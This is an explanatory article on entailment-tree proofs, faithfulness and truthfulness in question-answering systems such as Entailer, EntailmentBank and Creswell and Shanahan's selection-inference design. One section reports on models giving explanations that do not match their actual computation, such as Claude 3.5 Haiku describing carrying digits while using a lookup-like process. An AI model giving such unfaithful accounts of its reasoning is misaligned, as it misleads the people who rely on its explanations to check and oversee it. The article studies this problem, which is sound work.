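# Faithfulness and truthfulness of multi-step reasoning proofs in question answering

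## What it means to prove an answer in plain language

Some question-answering systems support an answer with a proof in ordinary English. The proof is a set of short statements arranged in levels, where the answer follows from the statements directly below it, and some of those follow from statements further down. Researchers usually call this structure an entailment tree. It is shaped like a proof in formal logic, but each step only has to be one that a sensible reader would accept, which is a looser standard than logical necessity. Such proofs are appealing because readers can check them. If the answer is wrong, the fault should lie in a particular statement or link, which a person who knows the subject can find. Whether correct answers and sound proofs occur together has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on what "follows" means.

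### From a question to a tree

*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, a set of 5,957 four-option science questions. In one question, the options for what a magnet will stick to are a belt buckle, a wooden table, a plastic cup and a paper plate. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) presents a system of the same name that answers such questions by trying to prove each option in turn.

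A proof needs a statement that can be true or false, so Entailer merges the question with each answer option into a declarative sentence, called the hypothesis. A question with four options gives four hypotheses, such as "a magnet will stick to a belt buckle" and "a magnet will stick to a wooden table". A true/false question gives two. For an open-ended question, another system must first suggest candidate answers.

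For the magnet, the conversion only requires pasting the option onto the end of the question, but it is often harder. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, studied the task on its own, for example turning "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" into "Liz called Taylor". Their hand-written rules turned a question about Madonna's date of birth into "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958". A neural model that they trained on about 100,000 examples chose the right preposition, but given "Where is someone overlooked?" and "American society", it wrote "Someone overlooked is in American society", which is a different claim. In a proof, changing the claim is worse than using the wrong preposition, because every statement further down would then help prove the wrong sentence.

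With a hypothesis in hand, the next job is to find premises, meaning statements that would together support it. Entailer's proof for the belt buckle looks like this:

- A magnet will stick to a belt buckle. *(root)*
  - A magnet will stick to magnetic metals. *(leaf)*
  - A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic. *(intermediate conclusion)*
    - A belt buckle is made of metal. *(leaf)*
    - Metal is sometimes magnetic. *(leaf)*

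The hypothesis is the root of the tree, and the leaves are the statements that the proof takes as given. The claim that a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic is an intermediate conclusion, drawn from the two leaves under it and used as a premise for the root. A step is one set of premises together with the single conclusion drawn from them, so this tree has two steps. Tafjord and colleagues call such trees "proofs" but note that the word is approximate, since the trees lack the guarantees of formal deduction.

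### What counts as following

These trees use a standard from a series of contests on "textual entailment" that began in 2005. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined the term in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), from PASCAL, the research network that ran the contest. A text entails a hypothesis if people reading the text would typically infer the hypothesis from it. For example, a report that a politician visited Peugeot's renovated car factory entails that Peugeot manufactures cars, although the report doesn't state this. Similarly, the premises of a step in a tree entail its conclusion if a person who accepted the premises would reasonably accept the conclusion.

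The organisers knowingly departed from strict logic. One of their examples describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have died of his wounds in 1994, but the annotators still marked the pair as entailment because the inference is very probable. Guidelines reprinted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) also let annotators assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO and that the president of a country is one of its citizens.

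*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes three relations that the word "entailment" covers. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", regardless of what "tall" and "thin" mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean. "Some students managed to pass the exam" only suggests that some students failed, though many annotators would accept the inference.

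The belt-buckle proof belongs at the loose end of this range. Swapping the nouns in its lower step gives an argument of the same form: solid objects are sometimes magnetic, a wooden table is a solid object, so a wooden table is sometimes magnetic. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Formal validity depends on form alone, so neither argument is formally valid. People accept the original step because they already know that many buckles contain steel, which is not in the tree. The upper step also has a gap, because "sometimes" is missing from the root.

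Everyday generalisations also have exceptions. Tafjord and colleagues give an example from Entailer's errors: seeds are often found inside fruits, and a strawberry is a kind of fruit, so seeds are often found inside a strawberry. Most people would accept this step until they remembered that a strawberry's seeds are on the outside.

Careful writers leave support out as well. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) examined 386 derivations that people had written for logic problems, with each step citing the premises it used. A language model translated the steps into formal logic, and a solver checked them. Only 202 of the derivations (52.3%) passed in full. Of the 230 steps that did not follow from their cited premises, 191 did follow once the solver could use every premise in the problem. The usual fault was therefore a missing citation. Bad reasoning was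 rare, with 21 of the remaining 39 failures traced to human reasoning errors. People are likely to leave larger gaps in everyday science, where the premises are not numbered and in front of them as they are in logic problems.

All this makes "would a person infer it?" an imprecise test. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, blame the lack of a clear protocol for much of the noise in this field's data. When crowdworkers judged steps that Entailer had generated, two annotators gave the same verdict 70% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.34. Weir and colleagues replaced the yes/no question with five-point scales and a list of more than 30 conditions, and agreement rose to 79%, with an alpha of 0.53. Some of that gain may have come from using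 four of the paper's own authors as annotators.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou have a deeper objection to the practice, which they call "entailment by democracy". They think it is reasonable for describing how people use language, but argue that it gives no basis for rejecting an inference that most people find convincing, and that a model could score well by copying common fallacies. This seems right, and it matters more for proofs than for the original contests, since a proof is meant to show that an answer deserves belief. But the strict alternative takes much more work. A formally valid proof about the belt buckle would need premises about what buckles usually contain and which alloys are magnetic, and a decision about what "will stick to" means for a brass buckle.

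### A tree for a false answer

One can write a tree for a wrong option. For the wooden table, the premises could be that a magnet will stick to wood and that a wooden table is made of wood. This step is valid, meaning that its conclusion would follow if its premises were true, but the first premise is false. Another tree could start from the true premises above about solid objects and take the invalid step.

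Tafjord and colleagues produced such trees by running an early version of Entailer, with its checks switched off, on wrong answers to school-science questions. It generated 3,939 one-step proofs. In one of them, the conclusion that a rabbit has six legs follows from the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs.

A proof tree with a false root must contain a false leaf or an invalid step. If all the leaves were true and every step carried truth from its premises to its conclusion, the lowest intermediate conclusions would be true, and so would the ones above them, all the way up to the root.

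The crowdworkers who annotated these proofs first judged whether each premise was generally true. They then judged separately whether they would believe the conclusion if they were convinced of all the premises. The instructions give the example of a proof that dogs can fly because dogs are animals and animals can fly. The second premise is false, but the conclusion still follows from the premises.

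The form also had a box for a third situation, in which the facts are generally correct and the reasoning looks fine, but they do not hold in the particular case. The strawberry example fits this description, and it shows that the argument above depends on strict validity. If a step only has to be one that a reasonable person would accept, a false conclusion can rest on leaves that are all generally true. One can either call the strawberry step invalid after the fact or admit that a good tree gives strong reasons for its conclusion but does not guarantee it.

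In practice, a strict enough standard seems to catch most of these cases, at least in elementary science. Weir and colleagues graded 267 one-step breakdowns of science hypotheses, and none that argued for a wrong answer passed. The graders rated whether the premises of these breakdowns were true. They didn't do this for breakdowns drawn from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, because few people know such facts offhand (whether one Chinese city lies further west than another, for example). In that group, some arguments for wrong answers passed; their conclusions would have followed if their premises had been true.

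### How a tree differs from a supporting sentence or a chain of thought

Older explanation systems mostly returned a sentence or two of evidence, often called a rationale. For the magnet question, a search engine might find "A magnet will stick to magnetic metals". The sentence is true and relevant, but it does not mention buckles, so the reader has to work out how it applies to a buckle.

OpenBookQA's questions are designed around this gap. Each starts from one of 1,326 science facts, such as that metals conduct electricity, and also requires a piece of common knowledge, such as that a suit of armor is made of metal. In the original 2018 experiments, giving a baseline system the science fact improved its accuracy by about 5%. Adding the second fact brought accuracy to 76%, against roughly 92% for people. Models have since improved enormously, so these scores are out of date, but the design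 still illustrates that a single relevant fact is rarely enough to prove an answer.

A chain of thought, the free-form reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, can contain the same statements as a tree, but it does not record which statements support which. An example is "Belt buckles are metal, magnets attract many metals, so the answer is the buckle." The format also does not require the answer to follow from the text, or the model to judge the statements true when asked about them separately. Tafjord and colleagues call these two properties "faithful" and "truthful", and they built Entailer to have both.

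One can try to recover a proof's structure after a model has written its reasoning. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) treats a chain of thought as a sequence of separate claims and defines what it would take for each to follow from earlier ones. One can also ask for the structure at the outset. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a language model has to output an ordered list of claims, each naming the premises and earlier claims supporting it, and a program rejects any output that cites missing premises or claims or contains circular reasoning. The model could repair a rejected output once, and only 2 of 4,085 runs still failed to yield a usable structure. This suggests that current models have little trouble producing the form of a proof, but the program does not check whether the steps are correct.

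### EntailmentBank

Researchers needed examples to train a system to write trees, but no collection of multi-step trees existed until Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) introduced EntailmentBank in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. They picked 1,840 questions at random from the 7,787 in ARC, a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions, and had people write a tree for the correct answer to each.

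Three trained graduate and undergraduate students built the trees. For each question, a drag-and-drop tool showed the annotator a pool of facts that a ranking model had judged relevant, all from WorldTree, an existing collection of elementary science and general knowledge. The annotator picked out the useful facts, combined some of them into intermediate conclusions, and worked upwards until a conclusion answered the question. If a needed fact was missing, the annotator wrote it in. Some additions were scientific, and others described the situation in the question, such as a ball rolling down a hill. A second person then reviewed every step. Each tree took about 20 minutes on average, and the whole set took about 600 paid hours.

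In their guidelines, Dalvi and colleagues asked annotators to write steps that a person would typically infer, with a single inference in each, and to include everything a young child would need to know. The resulting trees can therefore seem laborious. For example, one step combines a rule about light hitting reflective objects with the fact that a mirror is a kind of reflective object, and concludes that the rule applies to mirrors. The researchers wanted the full derivation written out, and left for later the question of how much of it to show a user.

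The finished trees contain 5,881 steps in total, with an average of 3.2 steps and 7.6 statements per tree. Half the trees have one or two steps, and the longest has 17. In a sample of 100 steps, about a third applied a specific scientific rule to a case. The rest made other kinds of inference, such as substituting one term for another or joining two facts.

The set has trees only for correct answers, so a model trained on it alone gets no examples of bad steps. This is why Tafjord and colleagues collected proofs about six-legged rabbits. The annotators also knew the right answer before they started, so a system trained on their trees learns from arguments for a known conclusion rather than records of how anyone reached it. Each tree is also only one of several that could have worked, which complicates using them to grade a model's work.

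Researchers have also tested proof-writing systems on less similar material. QuaRTz, a 2019 dataset, asks about qualitative relationships, such as whether more of one thing means more or less of another. ProofWriter, a 2021 system with its own data, works on English that a program generated from formal logic using templates. A typical rule says that anyone young and round is kind. The sentences sound unnatural, but the text includes every fact and rule that counts, and what follows from them is exact.

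## What "faithful" and "truthful" mean

In ProofWriter's artificial English, a proof is good if every step follows from the stated facts. A proof about the real world can be good or bad in more ways, especially when the language model that wrote it can also judge statements true or false. Researchers use "faithful" and "truthful" for several of these qualities, and two papers that both call a proof faithful may mean quite different things.

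### Five properties of a good proof

Suppose a user asks a system whether dolphins breathe air and supplies four facts to work from: dolphins are mammals, all mammals breathe air, dolphins live in the sea, and some sea animals breathe air. Ideally, the system's proof would have all five properties in the left-hand column below. Each proof in the middle column lacks only one of them and still supports the right answer.

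| Missing property | Premises offered for "Dolphins breathe air" | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Each step is valid | Dolphins live in the sea. Some sea animals breathe air. | The same argument would work for sharks. |
| Every premise is a supplied fact or an earlier conclusion | Dolphins have lungs. Animals with lungs breathe air. | Both premises are true, but the system brought them in from outside. |
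| The leaves are factually correct | Dolphins live in the sea. All sea animals breathe air. | The user put the false second premise among the facts by mistake, and the model believes it too. |
| The model believes the leaves | Dolphins are mammals. All mammals breathe air. | The model used the supplied facts, but when asked separately it answers that dolphins are fish. |
| The system reached its answer by way of the proof | Dolphins are mammals. All mammals breathe air. | The model had already settled on "yes" and wrote the proof afterwards. |

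The proofs in the last two rows are identical, and nothing is wrong with the text. A reader can check whether the steps follow and where the premises came from, and a reader who knows some biology can check whether the premises are true. But reading can't show whether the proof matches the model's beliefs or played any part in producing the answer. That requires experiments on the system, such as querying the model about each premise or altering the proof to see if the answer changes.

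The properties also serve different purposes. If the leaves are factually correct and the steps are strictly valid, the answer is right, regardless of who wrote the proof or what they believed. Someone debugging the system would want to see what it actually believes and how it actually reached the answer, including any mistakes. The proof from "all sea animals breathe air" is worthless as an argument, but it is the most useful one in the table to a developer, who can predict from it that the system will go wrong on sharks.

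Requiring a proof to use supplied facts makes sense only when facts are supplied. Entailer normally generates its own premises, so any statement the model believes can be a leaf.

### Creswell and Shanahan's definitions

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, gave exact definitions for the properties that concern steps and supplied facts. They follow textbook logic closely:

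- A step is a pair ⟨*s*, *i*⟩, where *s* (the selection) is a set of statements and *i* (the inference) is one statement.
- A trace is a pair ⟨*C*, *T*⟩, where *C* (the context) is a set of statements and *T* is a sequence of steps.
- A trace is connected if every statement in every selection either belongs to *C* or is the inference of an earlier step.
- A trace is valid if it is connected and every step is correct, meaning that *i* follows logically from *s*.

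For example, let the context contain four statements: Flipper is a dolphin, dolphins are mammals, mammals breathe air, and anything that breathes air can drown. A three-step trace could run as follows:

1. Flipper is a dolphin, and dolphins are mammals. Therefore, Flipper is a mammal.
2. Flipper is a mammal, and mammals breathe air. Therefore, Flipper breathes air.
3. Flipper breathes air, and anything that breathes air can drown. Therefore, Flipper can drown.

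Step 1 selects two statements from the context. Steps 2 and 3 each select the previous step's inference and one statement from the context, so the trace is connected. Each inference also follows from the statements selected in that step, so the trace is valid.

If steps 2 and 3 were swapped, the trace would no longer be connected, because it would use "Flipper breathes air" before deriving it. If the steps stayed in order but the last inference were changed to "Flipper will drown", the trace would be connected but not valid. If the last statement in the context were "anything that breathes air can fly", a trace ending in "Flipper can fly" would be valid, because the definitions do not require the context to be true.

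Tafjord and colleagues use "valid" more strictly. They call an entailment tree a valid chain of reasoning only if its leaves are also true, which logicians would usually call a sound argument. The proof that Flipper can fly follows logically but has a false leaf, so it isn't valid in their sense.

The word "faithfulness" appears in none of the four definitions. Creswell and Shanahan define a faithful system as "one whose underlying computations mirror standard definitions of logical validity". Such a system must therefore not only output a valid trace but also compute each inference from the selection, and the answer from the trace. In their own system, one language model selects statements by citing their labels, so it cannot add a new one. Another model receives the selected statements but not the question, and writes the inference.

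They believe this design guarantees connectedness, but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that every inference follows. Connectedness still failed occasionally. On EntailmentBank questions supplied with only the facts they needed, the system used made-up facts in 1% of problems, probably because some selections were in the wrong format.

### Two senses of "faithful", and a third

Tafjord and colleagues define a faithful proof as one from which the answer follows. This logical sense of the word concerns only the relation between the proof and the answer, so it would apply equally if a person had written both.

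When they evaluate Entailer, however, they also use "faithful" in a causal sense. Entailer picks the answer option with the highest-scoring proof, so they describe the proofs as faithful explanations of why it chose its answer. They also tried a version that could use the model's direct answer, given without a proof, if the model was more confident in it. In this version, they write, "we lose the guarantee of faithfulness". It chose an answer other than the one with the best proof for 16.8% of the OpenBookQA questions and 14.2% of the QuaRTz questions. The proofs were the same and supported their conclusions no better or worse than before, but they didn't determine the answers to those questions.

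The causal sense is standard in research on explaining models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether someone will reoffend, together with an explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will take it for the model's real reasoning.

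If faithfulness means this, people cannot measure it by reading explanations and rating them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users judge the answers, since sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, but they would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

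Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adopt the causal definition, but their opening example shows how easily the two senses can be confused. John has 13 Lego sets, which he sells for $15 each. He buys eight video games for $20 each and has $5 left. How many sets does he still have? In its chain of thought, the model calculates that 13 sets brought in $195, adds the $5 to get $200, and answers 0. The correct answer is 2. They call this unfaithful because the answer does not follow from the chain. But the chain relies on the assumption that John sold all 13 sets, which would leave him with none, so the answer arguably does follow from a mistaken assumption. Either way, we cannot tell from the text how the model arrived at 0.

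Lyu and colleagues also mention a third sense, from research on summarising and translating text, in which an output is faithful if it agrees with its source document. This is much easier to check, because we can read the source but have no record of the model's actual reasoning. A proof whose leaves are all supported by a given text is faithful in this sense, though "grounded" is a less confusing word.

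The best argument for the logical sense is that good reasoning is useful wherever it came from. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this view with the example of a model that gets a diagnosis right by copying similar cases from its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook reasoning and act on it. The paper warns that such explanations can hide systematic errors and lead people to trust the model too much. This seems right to me for the next patient, because the doctor can't tell from the justification when copying will fail.

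The logical sense is enough for someone deciding whether to accept a single answer, provided they check the proof. Predicting or repairing the system requires the causal sense.

### "Truthful" and "honest"

The two usages of "truthful" are further apart. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of a system that makes statements:

- Truthful: for every statement *S*, if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
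- Honest: for every *S*, if the system states *S*, then it believes *S*.
- Undeluded: for every *S*, if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must also be truthful. A truthful system isn't necessarily honest, because it could state a truth it doesn't believe, like the model in the table that believes dolphins are fish. A system with no beliefs that makes no statements trivially satisfies all three definitions, so these properties are worth pursuing only if the system must also give useful answers.

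Tafjord and colleagues call a proof truthful if it reflects the model's own beliefs, which is close to what Evans and colleagues call honest. In an imagined conversation, Entailer answers that a magnet can attract a penny, because a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic. If the model believes both premises, this proof is truthful in Entailer's sense, even though copper is not magnetic.

The match is not exact, because the two papers define belief differently. In Entailer, a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. Evans and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a system's beliefs should predict what it does when it acts competently and correspond to the computations that cause its behaviour. A model could easily answer "yes" to a statement without meeting that standard.

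Evans and colleagues prefer a standard of truth to one of honesty, partly because an outsider can compare a statement with the world without first working out what it means for a machine to believe something. They also worry that a system rewarded in training for both honesty and certain falsehoods could satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehoods. The equivalent for proofs would be to train a model until it output "yes" for all its own premises, which would make its proofs truthful in Entailer's sense but no more accurate.

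Their other reason is that honesty is hard to judge in systems with many parts. If a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false, it is unclear whether the company has been honest. The same problem arises for a proof system that uses one model to select premises and another to draw conclusions, if the two disagree.

However, a system can judge truth only by its own beliefs, so Entailer can discard premises it disbelieves but not false premises it believes. Showing its beliefs at least exposes these mistakes. In the penny example, the user sees the claim about copper, corrects it, and gets a better answer. This makes the property worth wanting, but "honest" would have been a better name, since most readers would expect the statements in a truthful proof to be true.

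### A faithful system can contain an opaque model

Some designs guarantee causal faithfulness, up to a point. In Lyu and colleagues' design, a language model translates each question into a program with explanatory comments, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program to get the answer. When asked whether an apple would sink in water, the model writes that an apple has a density of about 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre and water a density of 1, and that the answer is yes only if the apple is denser. The interpreter compares the numbers and returns "no", so the answer certainly came from the program.

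The program doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model may have recalled the densities and let the comparison determine the answer, or it may have recalled that apples float and picked densities to fit. Lyu and colleagues claim faithfulness for the stage that solves the problem and describe the translation stage as opaque. They also note that a faithful answer can rest on false information. In one case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, using a program that relied on the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

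*Logic-LM* (2023) presents a similar system, which translates problems into formal logic, and describes its reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful as long as the translation is correct. Faithfulness in the causal sense doesn't require a correct translation, because the solver still gets its answer from the formula when the formula is wrong, and anyone can inspect the formula to see how. The condition only makes sense if "faithful" also means that the reasoning is right about the original problem.

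The same limit applies to systems that reason in English. Entailer chooses between proofs by simple arithmetic on scores, but the scores come from a neural network. In one example, the network gives 0.998 to the step from "a paperclip is made of steel" and "steel is a metal" to "a paperclip is made of metal". The high score may reflect that the conclusion follows from the premises, or only that the conclusion is true. Creswell and Shanahan hide the question from the model that draws inferences, so it cannot use the question to guess an answer. But a model given "dolphins are mammals" and "all mammals breathe air" could still write "dolphins breathe air" from memory, because the design has much less control over how the model uses its input than over what that input contains.

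Barez and colleagues describe a mismatch of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. When the model added 36 and 59, researchers found one process inside the network that worked like a lookup table for adding numbers of roughly that size, alongside others that did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Every step in that explanation is valid and leads to the right total, but the explanation leaves out the lookup.

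Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against taking any model's built-in interpretability on trust. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which many language models weight different parts of their input. Some researchers had treated attention weights as an explanation until others found reasons to doubt that the weights reflect how models produce their outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies what it explains. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or kind of input than keep proving that each method is imperfect.

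### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on language-model reasoning tends to use the causal sense but differs on what it requires. Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct causal account of the model's underlying computation. It may leave out detail, but it has to include whatever was causally important. They list four conditions: the steps make a difference to the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning leaves out no critical cause, and it meets the proper standards of logic. They write that the last condition is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but a few lines later they call all four jointly necessary. The first position fits their definition better, since an accurate account of a model's bad reasoning has to include its flaws.

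*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) drops the logical condition. Its definition requires the prompt to influence the answer through the chain of thought. The chain must be informative about the answer and capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and altering the chain must change the answer. A chain full of errors could meet all three requirements.

Other papers still use an older or looser sense of "faithful" alongside the causal one. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives two definitions. Under one, reasoning is faithful if the model's steps and solution match the correct ones. The paper notes that this definition cannot distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from an explanation made up afterwards. The other definition requires each step to depend on the one before. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*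 (2026), which is about models that control robots, distinguishes "mechanistic" from "behavioral" faithfulness. Researchers can establish the mechanistic kind only by intervening in the computation, but they can assess the behavioral kind from the written reasoning alone. Behavioral faithfulness is closer to Entailer's definition than to Jacovi and Goldberg's.

A paper can define faithfulness causally but not test for causation. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions to label a step as faithful if it accurately reflects the model's internal reasoning. But the labeller sees only the question, the correct answer, the model's answer and the chain of thought. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using correct answers this way because correct answers draw attention to what the model should have done. The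 instructions allow the label "uncertain" when the text does not provide enough evidence to decide, which should be most of the time under the causal definition.

The confusion affects research as well as vocabulary. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain of thought, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, and estimated that 21.7% of the papers built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning shows what the model computes. The belief-based sense of "truthful" is also still in use. The same paper describes research into models' hidden knowledge as an attempt to get "truthful reports" of the information a model represents internally, which is much closer to Entailer's usage than to that of Evans and colleagues.

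## Building a proof forward from supplied facts

Building a proof is easier when the necessary facts are already supplied. In forward chaining, the system combines a few facts into a conclusion, adds that conclusion to the list of facts, and repeats until it reaches an answer. The supplied facts become the leaves of the proof tree, and the system treats them as true. It still has to pick facts that lead to the answer and draw only conclusions that follow from them, and early systems had trouble doing both at once.

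### Writing the whole tree at once

The first system for EntailmentBank was EntailmentWriter, which Dalvi and colleagues trained to write an entire tree in one pass. Its input is a question, the answer, the hypothesis and a list of numbered sentences. Its output is a string such as this:

`sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot`

"&" means "and", and "->" means "entails". Sentences 2 and 5 together entail a new statement, int1, whose text follows the colon. Sentence 4 and int1 then entail the hypothesis. If sentences 2 and 5 were "eruptions produce ash" and "ash blocks sunlight", the first step would be a good one. The model refers to supplied facts by label, so it only has to write the intermediate conclusions.

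Dalvi and colleagues built EntailmentWriter by further training T5, a general text-to-text model, on the human-written trees. The system doesn't check each step before writing the next. Even when given only the necessary facts, the largest version matched the human-written tree exactly for about a third of the questions, although some of its other trees were also good. They examined 100 steps from imperfect trees and judged 30 correct and 13 nearly correct. Among the failures, 41% just repeated a premise. In another 47%, the conclusion didn't follow from the cited premises because the model had used information from elsewhere in its input.

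The model's input includes the hypothesis, so the model has access to the conclusion the proof has to reach. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) gives an example with the hypothesis that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The premises are that a new moon is a phase of the moon, and that a phase recurs after 28 days. EntailmentWriter concluded that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2, although neither premise mentions June.

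Creswell and Shanahan found the same fault when they trained a version of EntailmentWriter on ProofWriter's artificial puzzles. One puzzle asks whether the cat sees the cat. The model's proof uses two facts (the cow is nice, and the cat needs the cow) and three rules:

- Nice things are young.
- Anything young and nice sees the cat.
- If something sees the cat and the cat needs the cow, then the cat is nice.

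These prove the answer in five steps: the cow is young, so the cow sees the cat, so the cat is nice, so the cat is young, so the cat sees the cat. EntailmentWriter wrote only three steps. It concluded from the first rule and the cow's niceness that the cat is nice, from the second rule that the cat is young, and from the third that the cat sees the cat. All three conclusions are true in the puzzle, and the last one answers the question, but none follows from the premises the model gave for it. The model attached the conclusions of the last three steps of the five-step proof to the rules of the first three.

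On ProofWriter, EntailmentWriter's intermediate conclusions matched the reference proofs more closely than those of Creswell and Shanahan's system, but its choice of premises matched them less closely.

### Selection, inference, halting and search

Creswell and Shanahan built a system that divides the work among four language models, each with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately and never trained the whole system to answer correctly.

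The selection model reads the question and the facts and outputs only labels, such as "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1." A program then replaces the labels with the sentences. This prevents the model from inventing premises, but it can't ensure that the chosen sentences belong together. For a question about the main function of a tree's trunk, the model paired the fact that a trunk supports the tree with a fact about cell walls, and the system concluded that cell walls hold a plant up. The system then combined this with a fact about bark, concluded that the cell wall protects the plant, and repeated that step until it reached its step limit. The supplied facts included "providing support is a kind of function", which would have answered the question in one step.

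An inference model that cannot see the question cannot fit its conclusions to the answer, but it can still reason badly. In one proof, the model was given that doing chores is a learned characteristic and that inherited characteristics are the opposite of learned ones, and it concluded that doing chores is an inherited characteristic. No later step used this conclusion, and the system still gave the right answer. When Creswell and Shanahan supplied the right premises, the model drew the expected conclusion at least 99.9% of the time on ProofWriter. On EntailmentBank, only 64% of its conclusions were close enough to the expected ones to pass an automatic similarity test. Some of the others may have been valid but worded differently, but ordinary English is clearly harder for the model than ProofWriter's templates.

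The third model, the halter, decides after each step whether to stop. It is first given the question and the latest conclusion, and outputs whether it can answer. If it can, a second prompt gives it the conclusion and the answer options, without the question, and it picks the option that matches best. If the halter never outputs that it can answer within a fixed number of steps, the system returns "Unknown". This design keeps the system from guessing when it has no proof and makes it harder to answer from memory. When Creswell and Shanahan left out the "Unknown" cases, accuracy was nearly perfect on ProofWriter and 87.5% on EntailmentBank questions supplied with only the necessary facts.

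However, matching a conclusion to an option is a weak test of whether the option follows. One question asks which group of animals is well adapted to living in a forest. The system's proof ends with "a deer and a squirrel adapt to their environment", and the halter chose "squirrel, deer, woodpecker". This is correct, but the proof mentions neither forests nor woodpeckers, and the same reasoning would work for the coyote, antelope and bison in another option. The halter can also choose a wrong answer after a good proof. For example, when the conclusion was that more specialised cells lead to the destruction of more disease-causing microbes, it chose the option that these cells protect the body by creating recessive genes in the microbes. Even with human-written proofs, it chose the right answer to only 88.8% of the EntailmentBank questions.

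The fourth model, the value model, scores partial proofs. The system uses these scores in a beam search. In each round, it extends every partial proof it has kept in several ways and keeps the few results that score highest, so one poor selection need not ruin the proof. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the steps are valid. For training, Creswell and Shanahan counted a step as correct only if it was valid and part of the shortest reference proof. They made incorrect examples by replacing one of the right premises with a random sentence and letting the inference model draw a conclusion. Many of these steps would be irrelevant rather than invalid, and none shows a bad conclusion drawn from the right premises. The value model therefore probably learned more about which steps lead to the answer than about which steps are valid.

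Search made a large difference on long proofs. The table gives the percentage of ProofWriter questions that the full system and an alternative answered correctly. In the alternative, a single model writes both premises and conclusions. Both systems use the halter.

| Steps needed | Separate selection and inference, no search | Separate selection and inference, with search | Single model, no search | Single model, with search |
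|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 94.1 | 98.1 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| 3 | 82.4 | 92.0 | 84.8 | 90.3 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 63.4 | 44.6 | 56.8 |
| Overall | 78.3 | 88.1 | 79.9 | 85.4 |

Without search, the full system scored 38.4% on five-step problems. Guessing would have scored 50%, since every question in this test had a true or false answer. Most of the system's misses must have been "Unknown", because it was nearly always right when it answered true or false. Given the reference proofs, the halter answered every five-step question correctly, so the remaining difficulty was finding the proof.

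Without search, the single model was slightly more accurate overall than the system that separated selection from inference. The reason to separate them is that the answer is then more likely to actually come from the proof.

### Showing the model its goal and checking the steps

An inference model that isn't given the question will often write conclusions that are valid but useless. Yang and colleagues think this problem is especially serious for real-world text, where two ordinary English sentences can support many different conclusions. Their system, NLProofS, gives the hypothesis to the model that writes the steps, then uses a separately trained verifier to detect hallucinated steps. The verifier is given only a step's premises and conclusion.

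NLProofS scores a whole proof by its weakest step. Supplied facts score 1, and every other statement gets the lowest of its step's score and its premises' scores:

score(conclusion) = min(score of the step, scores of the premises)

If two lower steps score 0.9 and 0.6, and the step that joins them scores 0.8, the proof scores 0.6, the lowest of the three. Each step's score is the average of the verifier's score and the probability the step-writing model gave it. During the search, NLProofS keeps all the steps it has found in one graph. If it finds a higher-scoring step to an existing conclusion, it replaces the old step and updates the scores of everything that depends on that conclusion.

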